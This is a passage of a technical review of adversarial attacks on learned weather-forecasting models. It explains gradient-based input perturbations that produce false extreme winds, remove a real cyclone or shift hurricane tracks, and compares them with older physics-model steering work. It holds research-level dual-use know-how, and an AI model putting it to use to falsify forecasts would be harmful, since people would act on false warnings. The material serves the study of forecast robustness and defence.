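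Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for classifiers, networks that assign labels to inputs such as images. For an input with *n* dimensions, random noise must be about √n times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes the label. If an attacker can use only *m* randomly chosen directions, the perturbation must be about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one, so an attacker with 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only about 10 times as long. The proof assumes that the boundary between labels is nearly flat, and the estimates closely matched the behaviour of several image networks.

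The ratio alone does not show that a model is vulnerable. For example, random noise of 0.1 °C at each of the 65,160 points of GenCast's one-degree grid shifts the average temperature by about 0.0004 °C, while raising every point by 0.1 °C shifts it by 0.1 °C. The second shift is about 255 times larger but still harmless. An attack on a storm forecast works only if the shift it causes, ε√n‖g‖, is large enough to matter to forecast users, which depends on the model and the day's weather.

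### What the estimate leaves out

Real analysis errors are correlated between neighbouring points, which usually narrows the gap between natural errors and calculated ones. Suppose errors came in blocks of 1,000 neighbouring values, all wrong by the same amount, and the gradient was uniform within each block. Only 5,000 errors would then be independent, and the ratio would fall from about 2,200 to about 70. If the gradient changed sign within the blocks, the effects of the errors would partly cancel again.

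The inputs also have very different scales. Surface pressure is about 100,000 pascals, while specific humidity is often below 0.01 kilograms of water per kilogram of air, so the same ε cannot suit both. Researchers therefore measure each variable relative to its own normal variation or error.

The sum g·δ is also only a straight-line estimate. As a perturbation grows, the model's response departs from that line and may level off, so multiplying a small measured effect by 2,200 can give a wind speed that the model would never produce. An attacker therefore changes the input in many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

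In an experiment with FourCastNet, whether the calculated perturbations were smaller than random noise depends on how size is measured. Arif and colleagues compared them with the Gaussian noise that had barely moved the model's average forecast. A perturbation of temperature over South America had 0.105 times the total length of the noise, and one that changed temperature worldwide had 0.565 times its length. Both altered the forecast substantially. But the noise covered all 20 variables, whereas the South American perturbation changed only about 60,000 of the roughly 21 million input values. At the values they changed, the two perturbations were on average about 2 and 2.5 times as strong as the noise, respectively. The experiment does not measure the √n ratio.

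### Growth over a rollout

Each pass through the network during a rollout can turn and stretch a perturbation. For a small perturbation, one can describe step *k* by a matrix Jₖ, called the Jacobian, whose entries give the effect of every input value on every output value. After *N* steps the perturbation is:

δ_N ≈ J_N … J₂ J₁ δ₀

*Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product to separate two sources of forecast error. Each step adds a new error, and the Jacobians enlarge or shrink the errors from earlier steps. Developers usually train and test a network on the new error and rarely examine the Jacobians.

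A perturbation can grow for several steps even in a system that eventually damps everything. Take two quantities and the same matrix at every step:

M = [[0.9, 5], [0, 0.9]]

At each step, the matrix M multiplies both quantities by 0.9 and adds five times the second quantity's previous value to the first. Both eigenvalues of M are 0.9, so every perturbation eventually dies out. The input (1, 0) shrinks immediately, to (0.9, 0) and then (0.81, 0). The input (0, 1) grows at first, to (5, 0.9), with a length of 5.1, and then to (9, 0.81), with a length of 9.0. Its length peaks at about 19 after nine or ten steps and falls below its original value at about step 55. Eigenvalues describe what happens in the long run, but a weather forecast may end while the perturbation is still growing.

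The leading singular vector of a matrix is the input of length 1 that the matrix stretches most, and the leading singular value is the factor by which it stretches it. For M, the vector is about (0.17, 0.99) and the factor is 5.2. For two steps, the matrix is M², the vector is about (0.09, 1.00) and the factor is 9.1. Singular vectors therefore depend on how far ahead one looks, and also on how one measures length, for example by the energy of the wind and temperature changes.

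A singular vector gives the greatest change in the forecast as a whole, while an adversarial perturbation is calculated to change one chosen quantity, such as rain over a city. Both work because a perturbation's growth depends on its direction. In a system with millions of values, random noise has only a tiny part of its length in any one direction. If one direction grows fivefold while all the others shrink by 10%, noise spread evenly over 5 million directions will shrink by almost exactly 10% in the first step.

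Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, found this contrast between calculated and random changes in Pangu-Weather. They added random noise to an analysis, ran the 24-hour network and subtracted the forecast made without noise. They then removed any overlap between this difference and the directions they had already tried, and used what remained as the next perturbation. Eight noise patterns and twelve rounds gave them 96 directions, from which they calculated approximate singular vectors. They repeated this every day from December 2024 to February 2025 for the region north of 35°N.

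Pangu-Weather strongly damped the random noise in its first step, and the noise took about four days to regain its original size. The singular vectors grew from the start, with wind changes mostly in the jet streams and temperature changes mostly near the ground. After two days, what remained of the random noise resembled the initial singular vectors but was much weaker. The perturbed fields contain about 13 million values, so a search through 96 directions probably missed the fastest-growing one. Forecasters have used singular vectors since the 1990s to keep ensembles from being too narrow, and Winkler and Denhard have the same aim.

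In learned models, errors of any size can grow much more in some directions than in others, even though these models have no butterfly effect.

### Why the gradient is cheap to compute

The gradient could be estimated by changing each input value in turn, rerunning the forecast and noting the difference in *q*. With 5 million inputs, this takes 5 million extra forecasts, or more than nine years at one minute each. Writing out the Jacobian of a single step is also impractical, since it would have 25 trillion entries.

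Backpropagation avoids both problems. It starts from *q* at the end of the forecast and works backwards through each operation, using the chain rule to find how much each earlier value affected *q*. One backward run gives the whole gradient and usually takes a few times as much computation as the forecast itself. Developers already use this procedure in training to find how each network weight affects the error. To find the effect of each input instead, they can keep the weights fixed and use the same software to compute the derivative of *q* with respect to the inputs. Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, note that for most AI models this takes a single function call.

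For a traditional physics-based model, specialists have to write a second program, called an adjoint model, which carries sensitivities backwards in time. It is difficult to build and maintain. Some newer models built on physical equations provide gradients automatically. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) uses gradients from NeuralGCM to find initial conditions that make a heatwave more extreme. *WRF-JAX v1.1.28* (2026) describes a physics-based regional model that can carry gradients back through 100 time steps. Those gradients are approximate, partly because the code switches between formulas depending on the state of the air, and backpropagation follows only the formula in use.

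Gradients remain usable over long rollouts. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) report calculating gradients through ten-day GraphCast forecasts and using them to adjust the ERA5 starting state, bringing each forecast closer to the actual weather. Over 732 starting times, the adjustments cut the average forecast error by 86%. An attacker could use the same procedure with a false target in place of the actual weather.

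To find a perturbation, the program runs the forecast, measures its distance from the target, computes the gradient, changes the input slightly, and shrinks the total change if it exceeds the limit. Imgrund and colleagues repeat these steps 50 times, and Arif and colleagues 1,000 times. The search can be unstable. When Arif and colleagues first restricted the changes to one variable, the gradients became so large that the search did not converge, and they had to cap the gradient's length.

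### When the forecast involves random draws

GenCast's gradient is harder to compute because the model builds each 12-hour forecast step from random noise in 40 stages. A two-day forecast has four steps, so it takes 160 passes through the network. Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every pass, which takes too much computation to be practical. The randomness also means that a perturbation that works well with one draw of the noise may have little effect with another, so the attacker needs one that works for most draws.

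Imgrund and colleagues replaced the 40 stages with two, one at a high noise level and one at a low level, which reduced the calculation to eight passes. They drew new noise in each round of the search so that the final perturbation did not depend on a single draw. When they instead used one noise level, as GenCast's developers do in training, the perturbations had 59% of the full method's effect on wind speed, 72% on temperature and 34% on precipitation. A rough gradient was therefore still useful, but a better one made the perturbations much more effective.

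Dobra and colleagues took another approach with cBottle, a diffusion model that generates atmospheric states from the date, the time and the sea surface temperature. They held the random noise fixed, so that the inputs alone determined the output, and calculated the gradient by solving an additional equation alongside the one that generates the output. The gradients predicted the model's own responses fairly well. For sunlight reflected to space over a small area of the North Atlantic, the typical discrepancy was 0.76 watts per square metre. cBottle does not make forecasts from an analysis, so this experiment shows only that a diffusion model can provide useful gradients.

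Random draws therefore increase the computation an attack needs, but they do not rule it out. They may offer even less protection in ECMWF's AIFS ENS, which runs its network only once per forecast step. An attacker would still have to find a change that works across many draws, but would not have to approximate 40 stages.

### Why do such sensitive directions exist?

The atmosphere has directions in which small changes grow, so a good forecasting model should have some too. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a network fail, offers several reasons why a network may have more of these directions than it should. This research began mainly with image classifiers.

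Fawzi and colleagues mention a conjecture from earlier work that networks behave almost linearly over small distances. If so, the argument at the start of this section applies nearly unchanged, and many slight effects can add up before the response levels off. Pangu-Weather provides indirect evidence for this, because full-size and tiny initial differences produced similar patterns of spread, as they would in a nearly linear model. Near-linearity doesn't explain why the gradient is large enough for the combined effect to matter.

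Another proposal is that networks rely on features that are predictive but fragile. Suppose a faint humidity pattern has usually preceded heavy rain in the training data. Using the pattern improves forecasts on average, so training favours networks that use it, even if a change smaller than the usual measurement error would erase the pattern. An attacker could then erase it without changing the larger weather systems. None of the weather studies above isolates such a feature and tests whether an attack depends on it.

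Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail, and some research links this tendency to adversarial examples. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, found that standard attacks can control the tracks of cyclones in GraphCast's forecasts but make the storms even more blurred than usual. They then draw on that research to try to generate sharper storms. Their conference abstract gives no figures, and using the theory in this way does not test whether it explains the attacks.

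The last proposed explanation is that training provides no information about states unlike any real analysis. Training penalises wrong forecasts only from states in the data set, so it does not directly penalise a wrong response to a change that never occurs there, such as a temperature pattern without the wind pattern that normally accompanies it. Two networks can therefore make equally good forecasts from real analyses but respond quite differently to an artificial change.

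Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, came close to testing this in a simulated layer of fluid that circulates because it is warm below and cool above. They trained four kinds of network on the same simulations, and all four forecast well, with relative errors below about 12% after 100 steps. They compared each network's gradients with those of an exact adjoint model by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns match and 0 when they are unrelated.

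| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Average similarity to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | About 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | About 0.3 |
| AFNO, the design used in the original FourCastNet | 3 | About 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | About 0.3 |

The second-best forecaster's gradient was no closer to the truth than the worst forecaster's. When Chen and colleagues perturbed the inputs, each network responded much as its own gradient predicted, so the wrong gradients led to wrong responses. Accurate forecasts therefore do not guarantee correct sensitivities, at least in this two-dimensional fluid. The experiment did not separate realistic changes from unrealistic ones, so it supports but does not confirm the idea of a missing training signal.

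The evidence is weaker for global weather models. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) cites a study that found physically unrealistic sensitivities in GraphCast and NeuralGCM. Vonich and Hakim's adjusted starting states also suggest such sensitivities. They cut GraphCast's error by 86% on average, but the same states cut Pangu-Weather's error by 21% at most, so some of the adjustment evidently suited GraphCast rather than correcting the analysis. This could be because each network has its own sensitive directions, but the adjustments may also have compensated for ordinary forecast errors peculiar to GraphCast.

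## How far have forecasts been steered in experiments?

Researchers have changed only the input to learned weather models and made them forecast near-hurricane winds over cities, omit a real cyclone and move a hurricane's predicted landfall. The published attacks cover four models: GenCast, GraphCast, the original FourCastNet and a small regional network for North America. In each experiment, the researchers had the model's weights and altered the gridded input directly, bypassing quality control and data assimilation. Some changes were far smaller than ordinary analysis errors, while others were so large that a forecaster would probably notice them.

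### False extremes over cities

Imgrund and colleagues ran the broadest test, on a version of GenCast with a one-degree grid (about 110 km at the equator). They drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and picked a random time in 2022 for each. At the grid point for each place, they tried to produce false forecasts of strong wind, high temperature and heavy rain. They altered the two ERA5 states from which GenCast starts and took the median of five ensemble members' forecasts for two days later.

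To set the threshold for an extreme, they found the largest departure from the seasonal average for each year and grid point. They then took the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima at each grid point and averaged it over the globe. At a typical place, a departure of that size would occur about once a century. They used the same threshold everywhere, so it was more extreme in some places than in others. Near the equator, where temperatures change little from day to day, it is far larger than any departure in the local record.

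Imgrund and colleagues express the strength of each attack as a percentage increase in noise, with an upper limit of 0.25%.

| Forecast quantity | Average noise level that produced a false extreme | Average shift at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 30.7 metres per second |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rain over 12 hours | Under 0.05% | 221 mm |

A tropical storm becomes a hurricane when its sustained winds reach 33 metres per second. At the limit, the attack added almost that much to the wind speed in the original forecast. The extra rain is roughly a third of what London receives in a year.

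Two older attacks on diffusion models did much worse: AdvDM, from research on image generators, and DP-Attacker, from research on robot control. Within the same limit, neither produced extreme wind or rain on average, and only DP-Attacker reached the threshold for temperature. Both work with one noise level at a time, which gives them a rougher gradient. Imgrund and colleagues did not compare the attacks with random noise of equal strength, so the experiment does not directly measure the advantage of a calculated change over a random one.

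Places farther from the equator needed more noise on average, but even the most resistant places needed less than the limit. Imgrund and colleagues suspect this is because the grid's points are closer together towards the poles. A region 1,000 km wide contains about twice as many points at 60° latitude as at the equator. If the noise limit counts every point equally, changing the region at 60° uses more of the permitted noise. They did not test this explanation on an evenly spaced grid, and they do not expect such a grid to remove the vulnerability.

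### What the noise percentages mean

Imgrund and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the method adds a faint pattern to every variable across the whole grid. The percentages describe the strength of that pattern relative to the background error, not the share of values changed. The researchers estimated the background error by comparing GenCast's own 12-hour forecasts with the ERA5 states for the same times.

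The 0.25% limit is intended to represent control of a single satellite. About 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's analysis, so each accounts on average for about 1% of the total observation error, and 0.25% is meant as a cautious lower figure. This comparison covers only the amount of noise, not whether one satellite could produce the required pattern.

Their wording allows two readings of the limit. Let σb be the standard deviation of the background error and ε that of the perturbation. On the first reading, the perturbation itself is 0.25% as strong as the background error, so ε = 0.0025σb. On the second, the total noise rises by 0.25% when the attacker adds the perturbation. Because the variances of independent errors add, this means:

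√(σb² + ε²) = 1.0025σb, so ε = σb√(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.071σb

| Stated noise level | Perturbation as a share of background error, first reading | Perturbation as a share of background error, second reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 3.2% |
| 0.08% | 0.08% | 4.0% |
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 7.1% |

If the background error in temperature is 1 °C, the limit is 0.0025 °C under the first interpretation and about 0.07 °C under the second.

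The study's results fit the second reading better. Imgrund and colleagues ran a statistical test for excess noise, which flagged 46% of DP-Attacker's temperature attacks but only 3% of their own. On the first reading, a perturbation at the limit would raise the variance of the input by about 0.0006%. A variance estimated from 5 million values varies by about 0.06% by chance, a hundred times as much. The test could then hardly have distinguished the two methods, since DP-Attacker also reached the temperature threshold within the limit on average.

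The size of the temperature shift also favours the second reading. The two input states together hold more than 10 million values, so by the √n estimate a calculated change can have at most about 3,200 times the effect of random noise of the same strength. If a perturbation of 0.0025σb shifted the forecast by 24.6 °C, then random noise as strong as the full background error would shift it by at least 24.6/(3,200 × 0.0025), or about 3 °C. That is more than the usual error of a two-day temperature forecast, and learned models tend to damp such noise. On the second reading, the noise would shift the forecast by at least about 0.1 °C, which is much more plausible. This argument assumes a roughly linear response, so it makes the second reading likely but doesn't prove it.

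A perturbation of 7% of the background error is still very small, and the main finding holds on either reading. But the 0.25% figure probably understates the size of the perturbation by a factor of almost 30.

The limit also applies to each variable's standard deviation over the whole globe, so it does not cap the change at any one place. Suppose the limit for temperature is 0.07 °C. An attacker who changed only 1% of the grid points could change each by about 0.7 °C, or by about 2.2 °C if they changed only 0.1% of the points. A local change of 2 °C would be much easier to notice than one would expect from the global figure.

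### Hiding an event or moving a storm

Imgrund and colleagues also tried to falsify the forecasts of three real events. They altered the input two and a half days before each event peaked and stayed within the 0.25% limit.

Cyclone Amphan caused widespread flooding in India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka in May 2020. GenCast's original forecast correctly showed the storm strengthening and bringing heavy rain. In the altered forecast, the rain over the target region disappeared. The intermediate steps showed the storm releasing its rain over the sea and weakening before it reached land. Cyclones sometimes decay this way, so a forecaster looking through the sequence of maps might not be suspicious.

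The attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave was less convincing. Imgrund and colleagues targeted only the eastern part of the heat wave, but the attack also removed the heat from neighbouring areas, and forecast temperatures on land around the North Sea fell to between 5 and 10 °C. They attribute this to aiming for the lowest possible temperature.

For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the researchers lowered the forecast wind near New Orleans, where the storm came ashore, and raised it at another site. The storm's centre, located by the lowest sea-level pressure, moved towards the second site even though they had set no goal for pressure. They map the new track but don't state how far it moved. The three events show that such attacks can succeed, but not how often they would succeed.

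In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) examined more systematically how well an attacker can choose a cyclone's forecast track. They attacked GraphCast's nine-and-a-half-day forecasts of ten major cyclones, including Haiyan, Irene and Zeta, on a one-degree grid.

GraphCast produces weather maps, and a separate program finds the cyclones in them. Deng and colleagues used TempestExtremes, which looks for points of low pressure with a warm core and links them into a track. TempestExtremes applies fixed yes-or-no rules, so an attacker cannot compute a useful gradient through it. Deng and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate it and used that network's gradients instead.

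This was difficult because cyclones occupy less than 0.01% of the grid points at any time. A network can be right almost everywhere without ever predicting a cyclone, but if training gives the rare cyclone points too much weight, it predicts storms all over the globe. Deng and colleagues trained their network on a small blurred area around each storm centre instead of a single point. The version they chose found 81% of the storm positions that TempestExtremes found, with few false detections.

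They tested their method, Cyc-Attack, at two points. When they altered GraphCast's finished maps, 75% of the tracks matched the target. Altering the two input states was harder because GraphCast had to produce the false track itself, and the match rate fell to 65%, with a false alarm rate of 24%. An older method, ALA, matched only 4%, although its changes to the input were more than eight times as large by the study's measure.

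The standard for a match was fairly loose: at least half the positions on a track had to lie within 2° (about 220 km) of the target. Cyc-Attack missed 62% of the target positions under the stricter count of exact grid points. When a forecast contained several cyclones, the target changed only one of their tracks, so some of the matches may be tracks that the attack did not need to change.

The distance between the target track and GraphCast's original forecast mattered a great deal. Deng and colleagues set four target tracks for Hurricane Zeta (2020), each at a different average distance from the original.

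| Average distance of the target from the original track | Target positions hit | Did the track count as a match? |
|---|---|---|
| 755 km | 0% | No |
| 480 km | 40% | No |
| 240 km | 40% | Yes |
| 180 km | 50% | Yes |

For the farthest target, the original storm disappeared from the forecast, but no storm appeared on the new track. In a separate run, Deng and colleagues tried only to remove Zeta from the forecast, and they succeeded. Removing the storm was therefore easier than moving it a long way, at least for Zeta.

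They say this may be because a distant target needs a larger change than their limit allowed, or because two input states don't offer enough control over the 38 forecast steps that follow. GraphCast may also be unable to produce some tracks from any similar starting state, even though someone could draw them into finished maps.

This study allowed much larger changes than the GenCast attack, since each value could change by up to three standard deviations of its variable. The altered winds and sea-level pressures stayed within the range that Deng and colleagues found in data for 285 real cyclones, but the altered geopotential, which gives the height of a pressure surface, went outside that range. Converted to metres, the 500 hPa surface reached about 6,460 m, compared with a maximum of about 6,030 m in the real data.

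The excess is physically large, although Deng and colleagues describe it as slight. The height of this surface depends mainly on the temperature of the air below it, and an extra 430 m would require that air to be about 20 °C warmer. A simple comparison with past extremes would flag such a value. Deng and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit would solve the problem, but it would probably also reduce how far the attack can move a storm.

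Froelich and Engelke used a finer 0.25° grid for their attacks on cyclone tracks in GraphCast. The blurring they found made the changes in temperature, wind and geopotential across the storm unrealistic, even in a version of GraphCast that other researchers fine-tuned to produce sharper detail. A fading storm can look realistic without much sharp detail, which may be one reason the altered forecast for Amphan looked natural.

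### Changes confined to one variable or region

Meteorologists may notice a change more easily if it affects every variable across the globe. Arif and colleagues therefore tested how well their method, WAAPO, could steer the original FourCastNet when they restricted where the change could go. They started from a 2018 ERA5 state and tried to make the 24-hour forecast look like the weather 120 hours after the start, rather than targeting a particular storm or heat wave.

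The first attack could change all 20 variables everywhere. At 24 hours, the resulting temperature forecast was closer to the false target than to the real weather. A second attack could change only the temperature 2 metres above the ground, and it moved the forecast towards the target in much the same way. It left the winds and pressures in the input unchanged, although in the real atmosphere they would change along with the temperature.

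Confining the temperature change to South America worked less well. The forecast changed only in that region, but the forecast temperatures there did not match the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that FourCastNet mixes information between neighbouring places, which dilutes a local change. The region covered 50 degrees of longitude and 75 degrees of latitude, including the whole continent and much of the surrounding ocean. This test shows that a continent-sized change can disturb a regional forecast, but not that an attacker can choose the result.

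Arif and colleagues also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring grid points, which made the change blend into its surroundings. Without this penalty, the altered region appeared as a visible block on the map.

They describe the changes as imperceptible, but at the altered points the temperature changes were typically about 0.76 standard deviations in the worldwide case and about 0.6 in the South American one. Near-surface temperature has a standard deviation of roughly 20 °C over the globe and the seasons, so if FourCastNet's inputs were scaled in the usual way, the typical changes were about 15 °C and 12 °C, which any forecaster would notice.

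A smaller change might also have worked, because the search limited the highest values and the roughness of the maps but did not directly penalise the size of the perturbation. Arif and colleagues show the match with the target as maps rather than error scores, so it is hard to judge how much a smaller change would have achieved.

Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) specify more precisely in *FABLE* what makes a local attack inconspicuous. They studied CLCRN, a network that forecasts a single weather variable, using daily rain and temperature data for North America from 2020 to 2023. The data cover 1,320 points on a one-degree grid, about a fiftieth as many as the global grid in the GenCast experiment.

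They judge an attack by three criteria:

- Closeness is the total size of the changes to the input, which should be small.
- Faithfulness has two parts. Inside the chosen area, the new forecast should match the attacker's target, and outside it, the forecast should stay as it was.
- Realism requires neighbouring places and successive days to remain as closely related as in the original data. For the spatial part, Deng and colleagues use Moran's I, a statistic that is high when neighbouring points have similar values and close to zero when the values are scattered at random.

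An attack often has to trade off steering the forecast, keeping changes to the input local, and keeping the input smooth. TAAOWPF, an attack developed for wind power forecasts, made the CLCRN model predict heavy rain over Iowa that the original forecast did not contain. But it visibly changed the input well outside Iowa and made neighbouring points less similar than they naturally are. Restricting the change to a patch avoids distant changes but can leave a sudden jump at the edge of the patch.

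FABLE deals with this by separating broad patterns from fine detail, using a wavelet transform. For two neighbouring values x₁ and x₂, the simplest version computes:

L = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and H = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

L represents the average of the two temperatures and H the difference between them. For 20 and 22 °C, L is about 29.7 and H about −1.4. Raising H by 0.4 and converting back gives 20.28 and 21.72 °C, which still average 21 °C.

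FABLE applies this transform across both horizontal directions and time. It allows larger changes to fine detail than to the broad pattern, so the overall weather map looks much the same. Deng and colleagues report that the method reaches its targets about as well as earlier attacks while keeping the input more realistic and closer to the original.

Their statistical test of realism checks only whether a temperature map has a natural texture, not whether the temperatures agree with the winds and pressures, which CLCRN does not use. A forecasting centre has those variables and could compare them with the temperatures. Fine detail may also be the part of a false signal that data assimilation is most likely to remove.

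### Can the results be compared or generalised?

The experiments allowed changes of very different sizes. On the more likely reading, the limit for GenCast was about 0.07 °C, or 0.0035 standard deviations, assuming a background temperature error of 1 °C and a standard deviation of temperature over the globe of 20 °C. The typical temperature change in FourCastNet was about 200 times that limit, and the maximum that Cyc-Attack allowed at any point was more than 800 times that limit.

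The studies set different tasks, so their results do not show that GenCast is hundreds of times easier to steer. Imgrund and colleagues changed every variable to raise one value at one grid point. Arif and colleagues changed a single variable to reshape a whole temperature map, and Cyc-Attack had to control a storm for more than nine days. A fair comparison would set the same goal, lead time and limit for several models, which none of these studies does.

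There is also little independent confirmation. Deng and colleagues' cyclone study adapted the search procedure from the GenCast attack and used it to alter GraphCast's finished maps. For the ten major cyclones, the adapted procedure had a match rate of 10%, compared with 75% for Cyc-Attack. The model, goal and point of attack all differed from those in the GenCast attack, so this is not a failed replication. The closest independent support comes from Froelich and Engelke, who used another model and have published only a conference abstract.

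The GraphCast results are probably the most relevant to a forecasting centre, since NOAA built its AIGFS by fine-tuning that model. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so a perturbation calculated for the public version might have less effect on NOAA's. None of these experiments tested whether a perturbation made for one forecasting model also steers another.

The GenCast result also does not show how a full operational ensemble would respond. Imgrund and colleagues scored the median of five forecasts, which passes the threshold if at least three of them do. ECMWF's learned ensemble has 51 members, and if many of them still showed ordinary weather, users would see a possible extreme instead of a confident forecast of one.

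## Are physics-based models harder to steer?

Calculated changes to the input data can steer physics-based models too, and researchers used them to move and weaken simulated hurricanes more than twenty years ago. The atmosphere amplifies some small changes strongly, so any model that forecasts it well must also amplify them. Learned models are easier targets in one respect, because an attacker can compute their gradients with little computation and over longer forecasts. It is less certain whether they also respond more strongly than physics-based models to a change of a given size.

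### Calculated changes in everyday forecasting

Forecasting centres have deliberately added fast-growing changes to physics-based models for decades. When ECMWF launched its ensemble in 1992, it altered the analysis with singular vectors, the changes that grow most over a chosen period, usually about two days. Small random changes would have left the forecasts too close together, because most such changes shrank or grew slowly in the coarse models of the time. ECMWF calculated the singular vectors with the adjoint of a simplified version of its model and scaled them to the size of ordinary analysis errors.

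Physics-based models, like learned models, therefore have directions in which small input changes grow rapidly. However, ensembles don't show how well someone could use those directions to steer a model toward a chosen forecast.

Many centres also make a calculation that closely resembles an attack each time they produce an analysis. In four-dimensional variational data assimilation (4D-Var), the centre looks for the starting state x that makes this sum as small as possible:

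J(x) = (distance of x from the background) + (distance of the forecast from the observations)

The second term covers observations from a window of several hours. An adjoint model computes the gradient of J, which the centre uses to adjust x repeatedly. This makes a small change to the background that moves the forecast towards the observations. If someone replaced the observations with a false target, the same program would look for a small change that moves the forecast towards that target.

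### Moving and weakening simulated hurricanes

The meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed in 2002 that people might one day control the weather with small, precisely calculated changes to the atmosphere. He and his colleagues then used 4D-Var to find such changes in MM5, a physics-based regional model. They wanted to protect coasts from hurricanes, but the same mathematics can be used to find changes that falsify a forecast.

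*Using 4D-VAR to Move a Simulated Tropical Cyclone in a Mesoscale Model* (Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner, 2002) simulated Hurricane Iniki, which struck the Hawaiian island of Kauai in September 1992. The study looked for a starting state that would put the storm about 100 km farther west six hours later. After ten rounds of adjustment, the storm ended very close to the target in simulations from two different starting times. The change hardly moved the storm at the start, but the original and altered tracks separated over the six hours, apparently at an exponential rate.

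Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues (2005), in *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, tried to reduce wind damage instead. They estimated the fraction of property destroyed, D, from the wind speed U in metres per second:

D = ½[1 + cos(π(90 − U)/65)], for U between 25 and 90

D, the fraction of property destroyed, is zero for winds of 25 metres per second or less, one half at 57.5 and one at 90. The program multiplied D by the property value at each grid point, summed the results and added a penalty for the size of the initial change. In the main experiments, it could change only temperature.

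The program cut Iniki's winds to around the 25 metres per second threshold at hour six, but they quickly strengthened again. For Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in August 1992, Hoffman and colleagues counted the damage from hour four to hour six. The storm was weaker throughout that period, but by hour eight damaging winds were spreading inland.

These experiments needed large changes. Hoffman and colleagues map the temperature changes on a scale of 4 °C, so the largest were probably several degrees. One was a patch of cold air directly over Iniki's centre, where a hurricane is normally warm. In *A 4D-Var Study on the Potential of Weather Control* (2005), Henderson, Hoffman and colleagues looked for the smallest temperature changes that would minimise Andrew's wind damage in southern Florida. They too concluded that making the changes would take a large amount of energy.

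For falsified data, Henderson and colleagues suggest measuring how likely a change would be as an ordinary error, given the known errors of the background and the observations, instead of its energy, which matters only for changing the real atmosphere. With a typical background error of about 1 °C, a change of several degrees would be fairly unlikely.

In the attack on GenCast, the limit on temperature changes was probably about 0.07 °C, more than 50 times smaller than the 4 °C scale of the hurricane maps. This gap doesn't show that GenCast is far easier to steer, because the 0.07 °C is a standard deviation over the whole globe, while the changes of several degrees are peaks near a storm. The changes in the GenCast attack also had two days to grow, compared with six hours in the hurricane attack, and they had to raise only one quantity at one grid point rather than weaken a whole hurricane.

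The GenCast attacker could also change more values: over 10 million across the model's two input states, compared with 400,000 temperatures in the Andrew experiment. If each value had a similar influence, the √n estimate would give the GenCast attacker about five times the effect for the same typical change per value. Hoffman and colleagues expected finer grids to reduce the changes needed, and in preliminary tests halving the grid spacing more than halved the energy. Their program also weighted damage very heavily, so it penalized large changes relatively little.

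### Do the equations block unphysical changes?

One argument for physics-based models is that their equations quickly get rid of some unrealistic changes. Away from the equator, large-scale winds roughly balance differences in pressure. If the height Z of a pressure surface changes by ΔZ over a horizontal distance Δx, the balanced wind is:

v = (g/f) × ΔZ/Δx

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and *f* measures the effect of the Earth's rotation, about 0.0001 per second at 45° latitude. A 10 m rise over 500 km therefore goes with a wind of about 2 metres per second. If an attacker adds the slope but not the wind, the air in a physics-based model starts to accelerate. This sends out gravity waves, which are ripples in the air that can carry much of the imbalance away within hours.

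The usual design of a learned model does not force it to do this, and its training data contain few unbalanced states. The network may damp a height change that lacks the matching wind, or respond as though the whole weather pattern had changed.

The hurricane experiments show that the equations don't block every unbalanced change. Henderson and colleagues' temperature changes put the simulated Andrew out of balance and made it lopsided, and the storm weakened as it became symmetrical again. When Hoffman and colleagues let the program change only pressure, the changes produced gravity waves that travelled in from the edges of the region at 70 metres per second and reached Iniki at hour six. When the program could change only humidity, it pushed some of the air above 100% relative humidity. So an optimisation program can exploit unrealistic inputs in a physics-based model too. The effects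 faded within hours, partly because the program had no reward for keeping the winds low after hour six, and perhaps also because the equations restored the storm.

Learned models damp many unrealistic changes, as Pangu-Weather does with random noise, but a gradient search looks for the few that they don't damp.

### Two models and one Atlantic storm

A direct way to look for unphysical sensitivities is to compare a learned model's gradient with that of a physics-based model for the same storm. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* for Cyclone Xynthia, which killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. Their learned model was SFNO, an updated version of FourCastNet. They took the physics-based gradient from a 2014 study by Doyle and others, which used the adjoint of COAMPS, a regional model.

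In both cases, the forecast quantity was the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay after 36 hours. The two gradients had very similar patterns. Both were largest along a narrow strip of moist air that stretched from west of the Azores towards Portugal. More moisture inside the strip and less on either side would strengthen the storm. Both gradients also showed an S-shaped pattern of sensitivity to the wind west of Portugal.

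SFNO's gradient was smoother and had lower peaks, but its total over the map was similar. It also differed in two ways that matter for an attack. Its forecast of winds near the ground was sensitive to humidity high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason for this. SFNO also depended much more on geopotential than on any other variable. They found the same dependence on geopotential in two typhoons and suggest that the network may not link its variables consistently.

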